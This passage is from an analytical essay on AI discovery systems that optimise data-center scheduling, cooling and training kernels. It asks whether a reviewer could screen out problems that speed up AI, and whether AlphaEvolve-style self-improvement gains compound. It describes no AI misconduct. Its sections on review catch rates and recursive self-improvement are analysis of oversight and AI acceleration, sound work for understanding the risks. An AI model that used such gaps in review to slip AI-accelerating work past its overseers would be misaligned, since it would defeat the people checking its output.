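| SchedMate | When training jobs run, and which share chips | A physical cluster | Average completion time 1.24× shorter |
| OptiCo | How to split a model across chips | Real GPUs | 1.84% above the best expert setting |
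| Glia | Which server gets a user's request | A simulator | Average completion time 2.2× shorter |

The larger gains were mostly measured in simulators, but simulation doesn't necessarily explain their size. SchedMate's simulated results were within 3.7% of those from the physical cluster. The systems also replaced existing methods of very different quality, and Google's scheduler was probably the hardest of these to improve.

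Even a small speedup can be worth far more than the cost of finding it. In one test, OptiCo raised the training speed of a 7-billion-parameter model by 2%. According to its developers, that would save about 1,280 GPU-hours over a trillion-token run, and the search cost 26 cents.

The most detailed case studies are in *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025), which used OpenEvolve, the open imitation of AlphaEvolve. One concerns mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks called experts. Some experts receive many more tokens than others, so the GPUs that hold them can be overloaded while others sit idle.

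The starting program sorted the experts by load and gave each to the least busy GPU, one at a time, which took about 540 milliseconds. An unpublished program from a leading AI laboratory took 19.6 milliseconds because it assigned the experts in a zigzag. For example, if eight experts have loads of 8 down to 1, four GPUs take the first four experts in order and the next four in reverse order, so each GPU has a load of 9. If they took both groups in the same order, the loads would be 12, 10, 8 and 6.

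OpenEvolve also found the zigzag, and its program took 3.7 milliseconds. The search lasted about five hours and cost less than $10. Cheng and colleagues describe the program as five times as fast as the laboratory's, although a summary table in the same paper lists it as twice as fast.

The practical gain is probably small, because the new program runs faster but balances the load no better than the old ones. With all three programs, the average GPU had 0.66 times the load of the busiest, so a lot of capacity still went unused. If the cluster rebalances once a minute and waits for the program to finish, saving 16 milliseconds each time frees less than 0.03% of the cluster's time.

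In another case study, OpenEvolve searched for cheaper ways to run jobs on spot instances, spare cloud machines that cost 60–90% less but that the provider can take back at any time. Each interruption adds setup time, and the job has a deadline. The best published policy uses every available spot machine whenever the job falls behind schedule, even if the machine will soon disappear. OpenEvolve's policy tracks how stable the supply has been and sometimes waits for a more reliable machine. It saved 7% more on average than the published policy, and 16.7% more in the best case. This makes computing cheaper for the customer, which Pilz and colleagues would count as an access effect.

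In a third, OpenEvolve placed models on GPUs at 18.5% lower cost than a published method. All of these results come from simulators. The expert-placement simulator has only 168 lines of code, and its test data came from two standard collections of questions and conversations.

*AUTOPOIESIS* goes further by rewriting policies while the system is running. Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2026) observe that no fixed policy suits a service whose traffic keeps changing. In their tests, a policy tuned for steady traffic lost 40% of its throughput during bursts, and a policy tuned for bursts lost 35% in steady periods. One part of their system serves users while another sends recent traffic to a language model, which writes and tests new policies. They report performance 34% better on average than existing systems, and up to 53% better. The system is for running models rather than training them, so it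 helps AI development mainly by leaving more chips free for training.

### Is knowledge of AI necessary?

Some scheduling problems don't seem to require the extensive knowledge of AI that the language models in these systems have. *Two-Layer Evolutionary Scheduling for Machine Learning Jobs in Multi-Cluster Environments* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses older evolutionary methods to schedule machine learning jobs. One evolutionary algorithm assigns jobs to clusters. Within each cluster, a formula found by genetic programming, which breeds and mutates small programs, ranks the jobs waiting for GPUs. The method aims to shorten queues and keep GPUs busy, and neither goal depends on what the jobs compute.

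Shen and colleagues make a more direct comparison using Primus, a system that chooses how to split a training job across chips. Its evaluator estimates the speed of each choice without running the full job. When the evaluator was a rough formula, an exhaustive search of 530 settings found a projected gain of 8.6%, while a language model agent found only 2.3%. Calibrating the evaluator with real benchmark runs raised the agent's projected throughput by 36%, while replacing a general coding agent with a specialized one added only 10%.

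So a good evaluator mattered more than a sophisticated search, which is further evidence against the argument from ignorance. But this is only one study, and it had few enough settings to try them all.

### Restarts and power sharing

Large training runs stop when hardware fails, so developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state. Saving often interrupts training, but saving rarely loses more work in each failure. If a save takes C minutes, failures happen every M minutes on average, and the run saves every t minutes, the share of time lost is roughly

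loss = C/t + t/(2M)

If a failure wipes out half an interval of work on average, the loss is smallest when the time between saves is t = √(2CM), where C is the time a save takes and M is the average time between failures. If a save takes one minute and failures come every ten hours, saving every 35 minutes loses about 5.8% of the time, and saving hourly loses about 6.7%. Deriving the formula takes only calculus, and it would be the same for a weather simulation. A real cluster also has to reload the checkpoint and warm up again after a failure.

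Shen and colleagues found no language model agents that decide when to save checkpoints or that handle stragglers, machines so slow that they hold up the rest. The closest is TSGuard, which uses engineers' past records to diagnose failures in AI jobs in production. Its developers tested its diagnoses but not whether it could fix the failures.

Chips don't all draw their maximum power at once, so an operator can share power among more of them than the site could run at full power, slowing some down when demand peaks. Suppose a site has 100 MW for chips that draw up to 1 kW each but average 0.8 kW. It could hold 125,000 chips instead of 100,000 if the operator managed the peaks perfectly. Shen and colleagues found no language model agents that set these power limits or schedule AI jobs around them, although AI jobs use most of the power in AI clusters. The problem looks well suited to a discovery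 system because results can be scored from meter readings, but conventional software may already capture much of the gain.

### Cooling

Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and pumps, chillers and cooling towers use additional electricity to remove it. Operators measure this and other overhead with power usage effectiveness, or PUE. PUE is the building's total energy use divided by its computers' energy use, so a PUE of 1.1 means that cooling and other overhead add 10% to the energy the computers use.

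Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe the best-known attempt to reduce power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data center's total energy use to the energy used by its computing equipment. They trained neural networks on historical readings from thousands of sensors, such as temperatures, pump speeds and power use. One group of networks predicted future PUE. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could avoid recommending settings that would violate the building's operating limits. PUE dropped when engineers turned the recommendations on in a live data center and rose again when they turned them off.

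The system cut cooling energy by 40% and total overhead by 15%. By those figures, cooling was about 37.5% of the overhead. In 2018, DeepMind reported that a later version, which controlled the cooling directly, was saving about 30% on average after a few months. A data center operator was surprised that it had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

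These results are old, and outsiders have struggled to check them. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the 40% claim because it was not peer reviewed or reproducible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count Google's system as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because public sources don't rule out a simpler system that only makes predictions. Whether the system uses reinforcement learning matters for comparing methods, but it doesn't change the size of the electricity bill.

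More recent savings are smaller. The 2026 cooling study cites savings of 14–21% from reinforcement learning in a production data center, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) puts early cost reductions from learned control in the low double digits. The same review criticizes researchers who predict energy use accurately for rarely measuring whether their predictions save any energy.

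Cutting the power used for cooling could reduce computing output, because hot chips may slow down. *LC-Opt* (2025) tested learned control in a simulation of liquid cooling, which pipes coolant to the servers. A controller for groups of servers cut cooling-tower power by about 8% compared with a standard set of rules and kept temperatures in the ideal range equally often, about 77% of the time. A version that could not control the valves dividing coolant among the servers saved the same amount of power, but kept temperatures in range only 65% of the time.

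### From cooling power to computers

Suppose a site can draw at most 110 MW and uses 100 MW for computers and 10 MW for cooling. If a better controller cuts the cooling needed per computer by 40%, the site needs only 6 MW of cooling for every 100 MW of computers. It can then run 110/1.06, or about 103.8 MW of computers, a gain of nearly 4%.

In general, if cooling takes a share p of the site's power and the controller cuts it by a fraction r, the computing power that the site can support grows by a factor of

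1 / (1 − p × r)

This is Amdahl's law applied to power instead of time. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that cooling takes 7–30% of a data center's energy. With those shares, the gains are:

| Cooling's share of site power | Gain from a 15% cut | Gain from a 40% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1.1% | 2.9% |
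| 9.1% (the example) | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| 30% | 4.7% | 13.6% |

New sites built for AI are probably near the top of this table, because their operators have already worked hard to reduce overhead. The example also optimistically treats all overhead as cooling. If cooling were 37.5% of it, as at the site Evans and Gao describe, the same 40% cut would make room for only 1.4% more computers.

A data center's power limit applies at every moment, but energy savings are usually reported as averages. Using cold weather to chill water saves energy in winter, but it doesn't let the site install more computers if the site comes closest to its limit on hot summer afternoons.

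### Who gets the freed capacity

One reply is that these are ordinary efficiency gains, and that counting them as contributions to AI would mean counting better light bulbs too. A cooling controller works just as well for a search engine or a bank as for an AI company. The same is true of much of AlphaEvolve's work for Google. In 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had cut the extra data that Spanner, Google's database, writes to storage by 20%, and had suggested compiler changes that reduced the storage needed for software by nearly 9%.

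Such improvements are equally available to everyone, but not everyone will use them the same way. A bank that processes a fixed number of payments will mostly spend less on computing. An AI developer that wants more computing than it can get will use the freed capacity, and AI developers have tended to use efficiency gains for larger training runs.

If the power connection is the limit and chips are available, a better cooling system lets the developer run more computers. In the 110 MW example, it makes room for another 3.8 MW of computers, or about 2,700 AI chips if each chip and its share of the server use 1.4 kW. If chips are the limit, the developer only saves 4 MW of electricity, worth about $2.5 million a year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is a small sum for a company with a 100 MW data center. Better scheduling and faster restarts help more in that case because they get extra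 work out of chips the company already has.

Power is also easier to redirect than stranded capacity, because the same megawatt can run an AI chip or a web server. The cores and memory that Borg recovers are only useful for jobs that need them. A system that makes cooling more efficient could therefore do more for AI training than a scheduler that handles thousands of AI jobs.

The reply is strongest for a company like Google, whose fleet also runs search, email and other companies' software, and where no published figures show who received the 0.7%. It's much weaker for a site that houses only AI chips, because any computers the operator adds there will run AI, even though the operator may install the same controller that a bank would.

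## Whether AI-relevant problems can be recognized

Inspecting a cooling controller doesn't reveal how much it will help AI, because a bank and an AI company can install the same program. Mathematical problems raise a similar difficulty before they are solved. If a rule lets a discovery system work on mathematics and generic code, except for problems whose answers would speed up AI development, someone has to identify those problems, often from little more than an abstract statement and an evaluator.

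Past cases give some idea of how hard that is. These five abstract problems all have a use in AI:

| Abstract problem | Use in AI | When people knew of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Write a tensor as a sum of as few rank-one tensors as possible | Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications | Before AlphaTensor's search |
| Pack items with several sizes into bins as they arrive | Assigning jobs to machines | Before AlphaEvolve's search |
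| Divide a graph into groups with few connections between them | Splitting a model across chips | By 2017, after older work on the general problem |
| Find a chain of polynomials that stays as close as possible to 1 | Updating parameters with the Muon optimizer | Decades after the mathematics |
| Arrange equal spheres as densely as possible | Storing a model's parameters in fewer bits | By 1982 for rounding in general, much later for language models |

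### Problems with a familiar use

A reviewer would probably recognize matrix multiplication and job scheduling as relevant to AI. Fawzi and colleagues mention neural networks in the abstract of their AlphaTensor paper, though schemes with fewer multiplications rarely help on AI chips. In job scheduling, Google started from wasted capacity in its data centers and only later described the problem as bin packing.

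Tensor decomposition as a whole is harder to classify. A tensor can represent any bilinear operation, meaning one whose output doubles when either input doubles. Fawzi and colleagues give polynomial multiplication and specialized machine-learning operations as examples. A reviewer who flagged every tensor problem would also flag problems unrelated to AI, such as simplifying quantum circuits, which a study cited by Novikov and colleagues did with AlphaTensor.

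Many fields also use graph partitioning. A graph is a set of points joined by links, and the task is to split the points into groups of limited size while cutting as little as possible. Suppose the points are four operations in a neural network, A to D. A sends 10 MB to B, B sends 1 MB to C, and C sends 10 MB to D. If each chip can hold two operations, putting A and B on one chip and C and D on the other means only 1 MB has to move between chips. With A and C on one chip and B and D on the other, 21 MB has to move.

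*Device Placement Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained a model to choose device placements for real networks. The model's only information about the hardware was the number of devices and the running time of each placement. *GDP* (2019) describes good placement as extremely hard even for experts, because it depends on the model, the compiler and the chips.

Tarnawski, Phanishayee and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Algorithms for Device Placement of DNN Graph Operators*, isolated the optimization problem at the core of device placement and gave algorithms that solve it exactly. Much of the AI knowledge probably went into formulating the problem. After that, a solver needs little more than a weighted graph. A reviewer given only that graph might not be able to tell whether it came from a neural network or a physics simulation.

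### A polynomial problem that became part of an optimizer

Muon, an optimizer that appeared in 2024, is the clearest case of AI training putting much older mathematics to use. According to *Polar Switch* (Du and Su, 2026), developers have used it to train several leading open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), including Kimi K3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4.

For each parameter matrix, Muon keeps a running average M of recent gradients. Multiplying by M stretches space by different amounts in different directions, called M's singular values. Muon keeps the directions but sets every singular value to 1. If M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and Σ holds the singular values, Muon moves the parameters by a multiple of UVᵀ.

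Calculating the singular values directly is too slow on GPUs. A classical method, the Newton–Schulz iteration, avoids it by repeating the step

X ← (3/2)X − (1/2)XXᵀX

Each step applies the polynomial (3x − x³)/2 to every singular value at once, using only matrix multiplication and addition. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. A singular value of 0.01 grows by only about 50% per step, so it needs about ten steps to reach 0.5.

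Other polynomials get there faster, particularly if they change from step to step. Finding the best ones is a problem about ordinary numbers. Given a range from ℓ to u, choose polynomials p₁ to p_T, containing only odd powers up to a fixed degree, to minimize

the largest value of |1 − p_T(… p₂(p₁(x)))| for x between ℓ and u

Amsel, Persson and colleagues proved in *The Polar Express* (2025) that choosing the polynomials one at a time gives the best possible chain. The first should bring the whole range as close to 1 as possible, and each later one should do the same for the range left by the one before. The researchers tested their polynomials by training a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on a billion tokens. Its final loss, a measure of prediction error, was 3.340, compared with 3.398 for Muon's original polynomial. This small improvement in a fairly small model came from solving a problem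 that can be stated without mentioning neural networks.

Mathematicians had worked on this kind of problem for decades. Du and Su list uses in control systems and eigenvalue calculations, and related work on signal filters. Amsel and colleagues drew on a method that Chen and Chow published in 2014, ten years before Muon. Research on encryption also helped to shape an AI optimizer. For the degree of their polynomials, Amsel and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Lee and colleagues, which Du and Su describe as a method for comparing encrypted numbers.

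A reviewer in 2014 would have had no good reason to flag Chen and Chow's work as relevant to AI. By 2022, a very well-read reviewer might have seen the connection, because a 2015 optimizer used nearly the same update as Muon. But hardly anyone would have expected that update to become common in large training runs.

More recent work on Muon is much easier to recognize as relevant to AI. *How Much Orthogonalization Does Muon Need?* (2026) points out that developers can improve the polynomial, the kernel that computes it, or both. Du and Su do both. They search for polynomials that stay within a limit on GPU operations and remain stable in 16-bit arithmetic, and their method takes 15.5–18.7% less time than Polar Express on square matrices. Anyone reading those constraints could guess that the answer is for an AI chip, but the abstract version of the problem lacks this clue because it doesn't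 mention hardware.

### Sphere packing and compressed models

Quantization stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits. A simple version rounds each weight separately to the nearest point on a grid. Rounding several weights together can give smaller errors, and sphere packing provides good grids for this.

One of them is E8, a regular arrangement of points in eight dimensions. The coordinates of each point are either all whole numbers or all halfway between whole numbers, and they add up to an even number. Maryna Viazovska proved that spheres centered on these points form the densest possible packing in eight dimensions. Rounding a group of eight numbers to the nearest E8 point gives an error of at most 1, compared with about 1.41 for a grid of whole numbers with the same number of points per unit of volume.

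*QuIP#* (2024) uses this arrangement to compress language models. It replaces each group of eight weights with one of 65,536 points from a shifted copy of E8. A 16-bit number identifies the point, so each weight takes up two bits. *Leech Lattice Vector Quantization for Efficient LLM Compression* (2026) does something similar with the densest packing in 24 dimensions. *E8 Lattice Key Quantization for Low-Bit KV-Cache Compression* (2026) compresses part of the data a model keeps about earlier text while it writes.

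The link between sphere packing and rounding is much older than these models. *E8-QAT* (2026), another compression method, cites a 1982 paper by Conway and Sloane for a way to find the nearest E8 point without checking every candidate. A specialist could have guessed decades ago that a good packing might help compress some kind of data.

Flagging every packing problem would still be a mistake. According to the work on the 24-dimensional packing, a compression grid needs three things: a fast way to find the nearest point, a short label for each point, and a fast way to get from the label back to the point. E8 has all three because it is so regular. AlphaEvolve's record is a single cluster of 593 spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions, and a denser cluster doesn't automatically give a grid with any of these properties. A reviewer would therefore need to predict what kind of answer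 a problem will have, which is hard before anyone has found it.

Even a correct flag can exaggerate the effect on AI progress. Compression mostly makes existing models cheaper to run, which is an access effect.

### When the purpose is missing from the problem

Some problems come from AI research but are of little use to it. One of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues gave to AlphaEvolve derives from a conjecture by the machine-learning researchers Benjamin Recht and Christopher Ré. The conjecture compares two averages of products of matrices, one that allows a matrix to appear more than once in a product and one that doesn't. For the ordinary numbers 1 and 3, the average product of two numbers is 4 with repeats (the products are 1, 3, 3 and 9) and 3 without. Recht and Ré conjectured that, for a broad class of matrices, the average with repeats is never the smaller of the two.

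Georgiev and colleagues introduce one problem as a matrix version of a classical inequality, but it came from an attempt to explain why some learning algorithms work better when they go through their data without repeats. They used AlphaEvolve to look for counterexamples to John Duchi's variant of the problem and found none. Developers already tend to shuffle their data and go through it without repeats, so a proof would probably have changed little in practice. A reviewer who flagged the problem because of its origin would probably have overestimated its usefulness.

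In another experiment, the same team deliberately didn't tell AlphaEvolve that it was working on how few triangles a network with a given number of connections can contain. The team asked only for 100 lists of numbers, and AlphaEvolve still came close to the known answer after the team fixed a flaw in the scoring.

So a system can solve a problem without knowing its purpose, and a reviewer who reads only the instructions may not learn the purpose either. The evaluator is more informative. In this case it calculated the density of connections and triangles, from which a mathematician would have recognized the problem. However, an evaluator shows only what its author is measuring, not what someone will later do with the answer.

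### Machine learning inside a pure mathematics problem

AlphaEvolve's search for a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications had a purely mathematical goal, but most of the work was improving a small machine-learning program. The starting program adjusted a multiplication scheme's coefficients much as training adjusts a network's parameters, using the standard optimizer Adam and a loss that measured the scheme's errors.

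AlphaEvolve then changed nearly every part of the program:

- It replaced Adam with AdamW, a variant that also pulls the parameters toward zero, and started the coefficients closer to zero.
- It added random noise to the gradients, the coefficients and the target. The noise in the coefficients fades to nothing over the run, so the search explores widely at first and settles down later.
- It added terms to the loss that penalize large coefficients and pull coefficients toward whole numbers and halves. It also randomly replaced some coefficients with noise while calculating the loss, which resembles dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training.
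- It increased the number of settings that the program varies between runs from 2 to 13.

These changes mattered, because AlphaEvolve found worse schemes when Novikov and colleagues let it rewrite only the loss. Results were also weaker without the stronger language model. This may be because general knowledge of machine learning helps here, but a larger model is also better at many other things.

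In Novikov and colleagues' image-classifier example, one edit is the same switch from Adam to AdamW. A reviewer who saw only that edit couldn't tell whether the program was for mathematics or for AI. A rule against machine-learning techniques would have blocked a result in pure mathematics, but allowing those techniques lets the system practice something very close to AI research.

It's much less clear that AI gains anything useful in return. A 4 × 4 scheme with 48 multiplications has only 2,304 coefficients, while a large language model has billions of parameters. Techniques that help a search escape from bad solutions at the smaller size may do nothing for a large network, and Novikov and colleagues don't claim that they would help.

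### Encryption code on AI chips

The opposite mistake is also possible. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so a cloud provider, for example, could process a customer's records without being able to read them. It takes hundreds to hundreds of thousands of times as much computing and memory as working with unencrypted data.

Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, used AlphaEvolve to speed up this form of encryption on TPUs, Google's AI chips. They rewrote the multiplication of polynomials, a central step in the encryption, as matrix arithmetic so that the chip's matrix units could do it. After 24 hours on 100 chips, AlphaEvolve had cut the time for bootstrapping from 10 to 4 milliseconds. Bootstrapping refreshes encrypted data so that the calculation can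 continue.

Nearly everything about this project looks like AI development. The prompt describes AlphaEvolve's role as an "expert hardware-aware compiler optimizer" for TPUs, lists the speed of the matrix units and the size of each memory, and suggests trying 8-bit numbers to double throughput. The same prompt could be used to search for a faster Gemini kernel. The optimizations are also used in AI kernels, such as unrolling a loop and splitting a large block of data so that the chip can load one part while it works on another.

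The biggest gain came from removing a conversion to 8-bit integers. The conversion was unnecessary because the values were whole numbers from 0 to 255, which the bfloat16 format, with its 8 significant bits, already represents exactly. Removing it depends on a fact about the encryption scheme, so the new code wouldn't speed up a language model.

The purpose was clear from the evaluator, which encrypted random inputs, ran the calculation, decrypted the results and checked them. The team had tried working on polynomial multiplication alone, but that didn't make the complete operation faster. That narrower problem would have been harder to tell apart from an AI kernel.

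Part of the project is ambiguous even to someone who knows all of this. Gorantala and colleagues also sped up two operations in CKKS, an encryption scheme for lists of real numbers, by factors of 1.31 and 1.18. CKKS is popular for machine learning on private data, so these gains help some people use AI. They do almost nothing for the most capable models, because no developer would accept the overhead of encryption in a large training run. Whether a reviewer should flag these speedups depends on which kind of contribution to AI the rule is meant to prevent.

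### How many problems a review would catch

Even a good reviewer would produce many false alarms, because problems useful to AI developers are probably rare. Suppose mathematicians submit 10,000 problems, of which 100 would be useful to AI developers, and a reviewer flags 90% of the useful ones and 10% of the others. The reviewer would correctly flag 90 problems and wrongly flag 990, so only about 8% of the flagged problems would be useful to AI developers. The reviewer would also miss 10 useful problems.

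In general, if a share u of the problems is useful, and the reviewer flags a share c of the useful ones and a share f of the rest, then

share of flags that are correct = c × u / (c × u + f × (1 − u))

The result depends heavily on where the problems come from and how often the reviewer raises a false alarm:

| Useful problems out of 10,000 | False alarm rate | Problems flagged | Correct flags | Useful problems missed |
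|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1,080 | 8% | 10 |
| 100 | 1% | 189 | 48% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1,800 | 50% | 100 |

The bottom row could represent an engineering company, where more of the problems concern chips and data centers. Screening is more precise there, but it also misses ten times as many useful problems. For pure mathematics, a low false alarm rate matters most. If an expert needed a day to examine each flagged problem, those in the first row would take more than four years of full-time work, nearly all of it spent on harmless problems. Mathematicians would also have to wait for the results.

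A second reviewer could check the flagged problems. If this reviewer had the same error rates and judged independently, the number of flags would fall to 180, of which 45% would be correct, but the number of missed problems would rise from 10 to 19. In practice the judgments wouldn't be independent. Two reviewers with similar training would probably both suspect the encryption code and both find nothing suspicious in a problem about polynomials.

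A catch rate of 90% is also optimistic, because a reviewer can recognize only the uses that someone has thought of. If 20 of the 100 useful problems have uses that no one will discover for ten years, a reviewer who catches 90% of the other 80 finds 72 and misses 28. The missed problems are not necessarily the least important, as Muon shows.

The answer to a missed problem may already be in a journal by the time anyone uses it, and the decision to approve the problem can't then be reversed. The use would be easier to recognize than the problem, since an engineer who installs a new optimizer in a training run knows what it is for. Checking when an answer is used would avoid most of the false alarms in pure mathematics, but would depend on cooperation from the companies that benefit.

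## Whether the gains compound

A reviewer who misses a few useful problems does little harm if each one leads to a small gain that stays small. The argument from small gains depends on the same condition, so it fails if each gain helps to produce another of similar size. AlphaEvolve has a feedback loop that could work this way.

### The loop between AlphaEvolve and Gemini

AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, helped cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues call this a novel case of Gemini optimizing its own training. If faster training leads to a better Gemini, and AlphaEvolve can use that better Gemini to find larger savings, the gains will compound.

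There is little evidence that AlphaEvolve finds more improvements when it runs on a better Gemini model. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve performs "increasingly better" as its language model improves, but they base this on one comparison, in which it found worse matrix multiplication schemes without its larger model. Both setups used models from the same period, so the comparison doesn't show how much more a new generation would find, especially in a kernel that AlphaEvolve has already improved.

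Each pass through the loop takes months, or longer if it involves new chips, which often take years to design. The 2026 update from Novikov and colleagues includes no new figure for Gemini's training time.

### How small gains add up

Suppose a first gain of size g leads to a second gain r times as large, which leads to a third gain r times as large as the second, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

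g + gr + gr² + … = g/(1 − r)

With g = 1%, the totals are:

| r | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 4.1% | 8.8% | 10% |
| 1 | 5% | 20% | No limit, at a steady rate |
| 1.1 | 6.1% | 57% | No limit, at a rising rate |

If a round takes six months, then after five rounds, or two and a half years, a loop that will stop at 10% and one that will never stop differ by only two percentage points. Early results are therefore weak evidence of which kind of loop it is.

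A later gain counts toward r only if the earlier gain caused it. If AlphaEvolve saves another 1% next year because engineers gave it a second kernel, r isn't necessarily 1, since AlphaEvolve might have found the second saving without the first.

### The limit within one kernel

Amdahl's law keeps r below 1 for any single kernel. If a second search sped up the Gemini kernel by another 23%, it would save 0.81% of training time, less than the 1% from the first, because the kernel now takes less time. A third would save 0.66%. Even if the first saving caused all of the second, r would be 0.81. The formula then gives a total saving of about 5.3%, which is the kernel's original share of training time.

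Searches also become less successful as a kernel approaches the chip's peak speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that a kernel running at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. Amazon's kernel-writing agents show the same pattern. Qu and colleagues report that 73–85% of the improvement on each group of problems came in the first 15% of the run. On single operations, the agents' kernels averaged about four times the baseline's speed. Perfect kernels would reach about ten times, so the agents' kernels could become at most about 2.5 times faster.

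Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to cause "growth spurts", in which it speeds up the parts of training that it is good at improving until the other parts take up most of the time. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Such agents may quickly run out of easy improvements.

AI research as a whole has much more room for improvement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. When one part runs out of improvements, researchers can move to another, as Google did when it gave AlphaEvolve a scheduler, a kernel and a circuit to improve. AlphaTensor can't be applied to most of these problems because it works only on tensors. Faster chips or kernels would shorten its week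 of training but wouldn't remove that limit, so the r of its own loop is probably close to zero.

### An estimate for AI research as a whole

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or more compute. Their condition is that the feedback from better AI to further improvements must exceed 1, which matches r = 1 in the formula above. They estimate the feedback in steps, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks:

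1. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points, judging by how scores have risen with training compute.
2. Each point raises the productivity of AI research by some percentage. This is the least certain step.
3. A 1% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, because both have roughly tripled each year.

For r to reach 1, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

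The economists roughly estimate that each point a model gains raises engineers' productivity by 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the best Claude model gained 16 points over the period in question. Sixteen successive increases of 9% multiply productivity by about four. At that rate, a 1% gain leads to a further gain of 0.065 × 9%, or about 0.59%, so r is about 0.59. A 1% saving would eventually grow to about 2.4%.

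Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. AI research needs chips for experiments as well as engineers' work, and the paper cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

It may also be too low, because newer models seem to add more per point than older ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

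The third step matters just as much, because uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress is enough to reverse the conclusion. The paper lists estimates from 1.5× a year for small training runs to 10× a year for everything that goes into a model. If algorithms improve by 2.5× a year and the other figures stay the same, r is about 0.49. At 10× a year, r is about 1.2, and the acceleration would sustain itself.

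Two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### AlphaEvolve's own loop

The same figures give a far smaller r for AlphaEvolve alone. Suppose it would save 1% of training time in each round even without a better model. The first saving makes Gemini about 0.065 points better, which makes AlphaEvolve about 0.59% more productive. The next saving is then 1.0059%, so the first has added 0.0059 percentage points, and r is about 0.006. Even if the better model added that much in each of ten rounds, the total would be only about 0.06 percentage points.

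The estimate is crude and omits other routes, such as the time engineers save and the possibility of training new Gemini models on AlphaEvolve's results. But those routes would have to be many times stronger than this one to bring r close to 1.

The difference between 0.006 and 0.59 comes from how much work the better model improves. If AlphaEvolve saves 1% a round, making it 0.59% more productive adds little. The same improvement across all AI research adds a lot, because better algorithms triple effective compute every year. So AlphaEvolve's gains probably don't compound much through AlphaEvolve itself, but they may compound through the rest of AI research.

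### What would measure r

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a similar threshold and separates the quantities that someone would have to measure. He defines a reproduction number

R = χ × a / σ

where a is how much a better AI system raises research productivity, χ is the share of that increase that reaches the next system, and σ is how much harder further progress has become. For example, if a better model could raise productivity by 6%, half of that reaches its successor, and the next improvements are 4% harder to find, then R is 0.5 × 6/4, or 0.75. Improvements fade when R is below 1 and amplify when it is above 1.

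His σ shows a weakness in the simple formula, which assumes that a gain lasts and doesn't make later ones harder to find. If AlphaEvolve finds a kernel improvement that engineers would have found a year later, Google's lead from it lasts only that year. In Burtsev's model, a small head start eventually disappears whenever R is below 1.

The speed of progress doesn't determine r, because more staff or compute can speed up research without strengthening the loop. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI systems can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. Bigger budgets could produce that acceleration even if r were well below 1, and a loop with r only slightly above 1 could look like ordinary progress for years.

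Burtsev's figures for AI are assumptions chosen to illustrate the model, not measurements. Measuring r for AlphaEvolve would take two experiments:

- Run AlphaEvolve with several generations of Gemini on the same kernels, with the same starting code and computing budget, and compare the savings. This shows how much a better model helps.
- Train small models with and without the resulting savings, at the same cost, and compare their abilities. This shows how much a saving improves the model.

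Google could run the first fairly cheaply. Someone would also have to estimate what engineers and other tools would have found anyway.

For the wider loop, Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, data and compute, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. They have almost no data on how much companies spend running AI for research. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would show whether a shortage of chips would stop better AI from speeding up research.

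Burtsev adds that r for one company can be misleading, because improvements spread between companies. Suppose two companies each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each passes on improvements worth 0.4 to the other. Improvements fade inside either company alone, but together the companies have a reproduction number of 1.1. Published algorithms spread improvements this way, as do tools sold to other companies, which now include AlphaEvolve. Amazon's kernel agents run on a model that Anthropic built, but Amazon's kernels won't improve that model unless Anthropic uses them.

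### The training-code speed test

Anthropic's speed test comes close to the first experiment, although it uses general models. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

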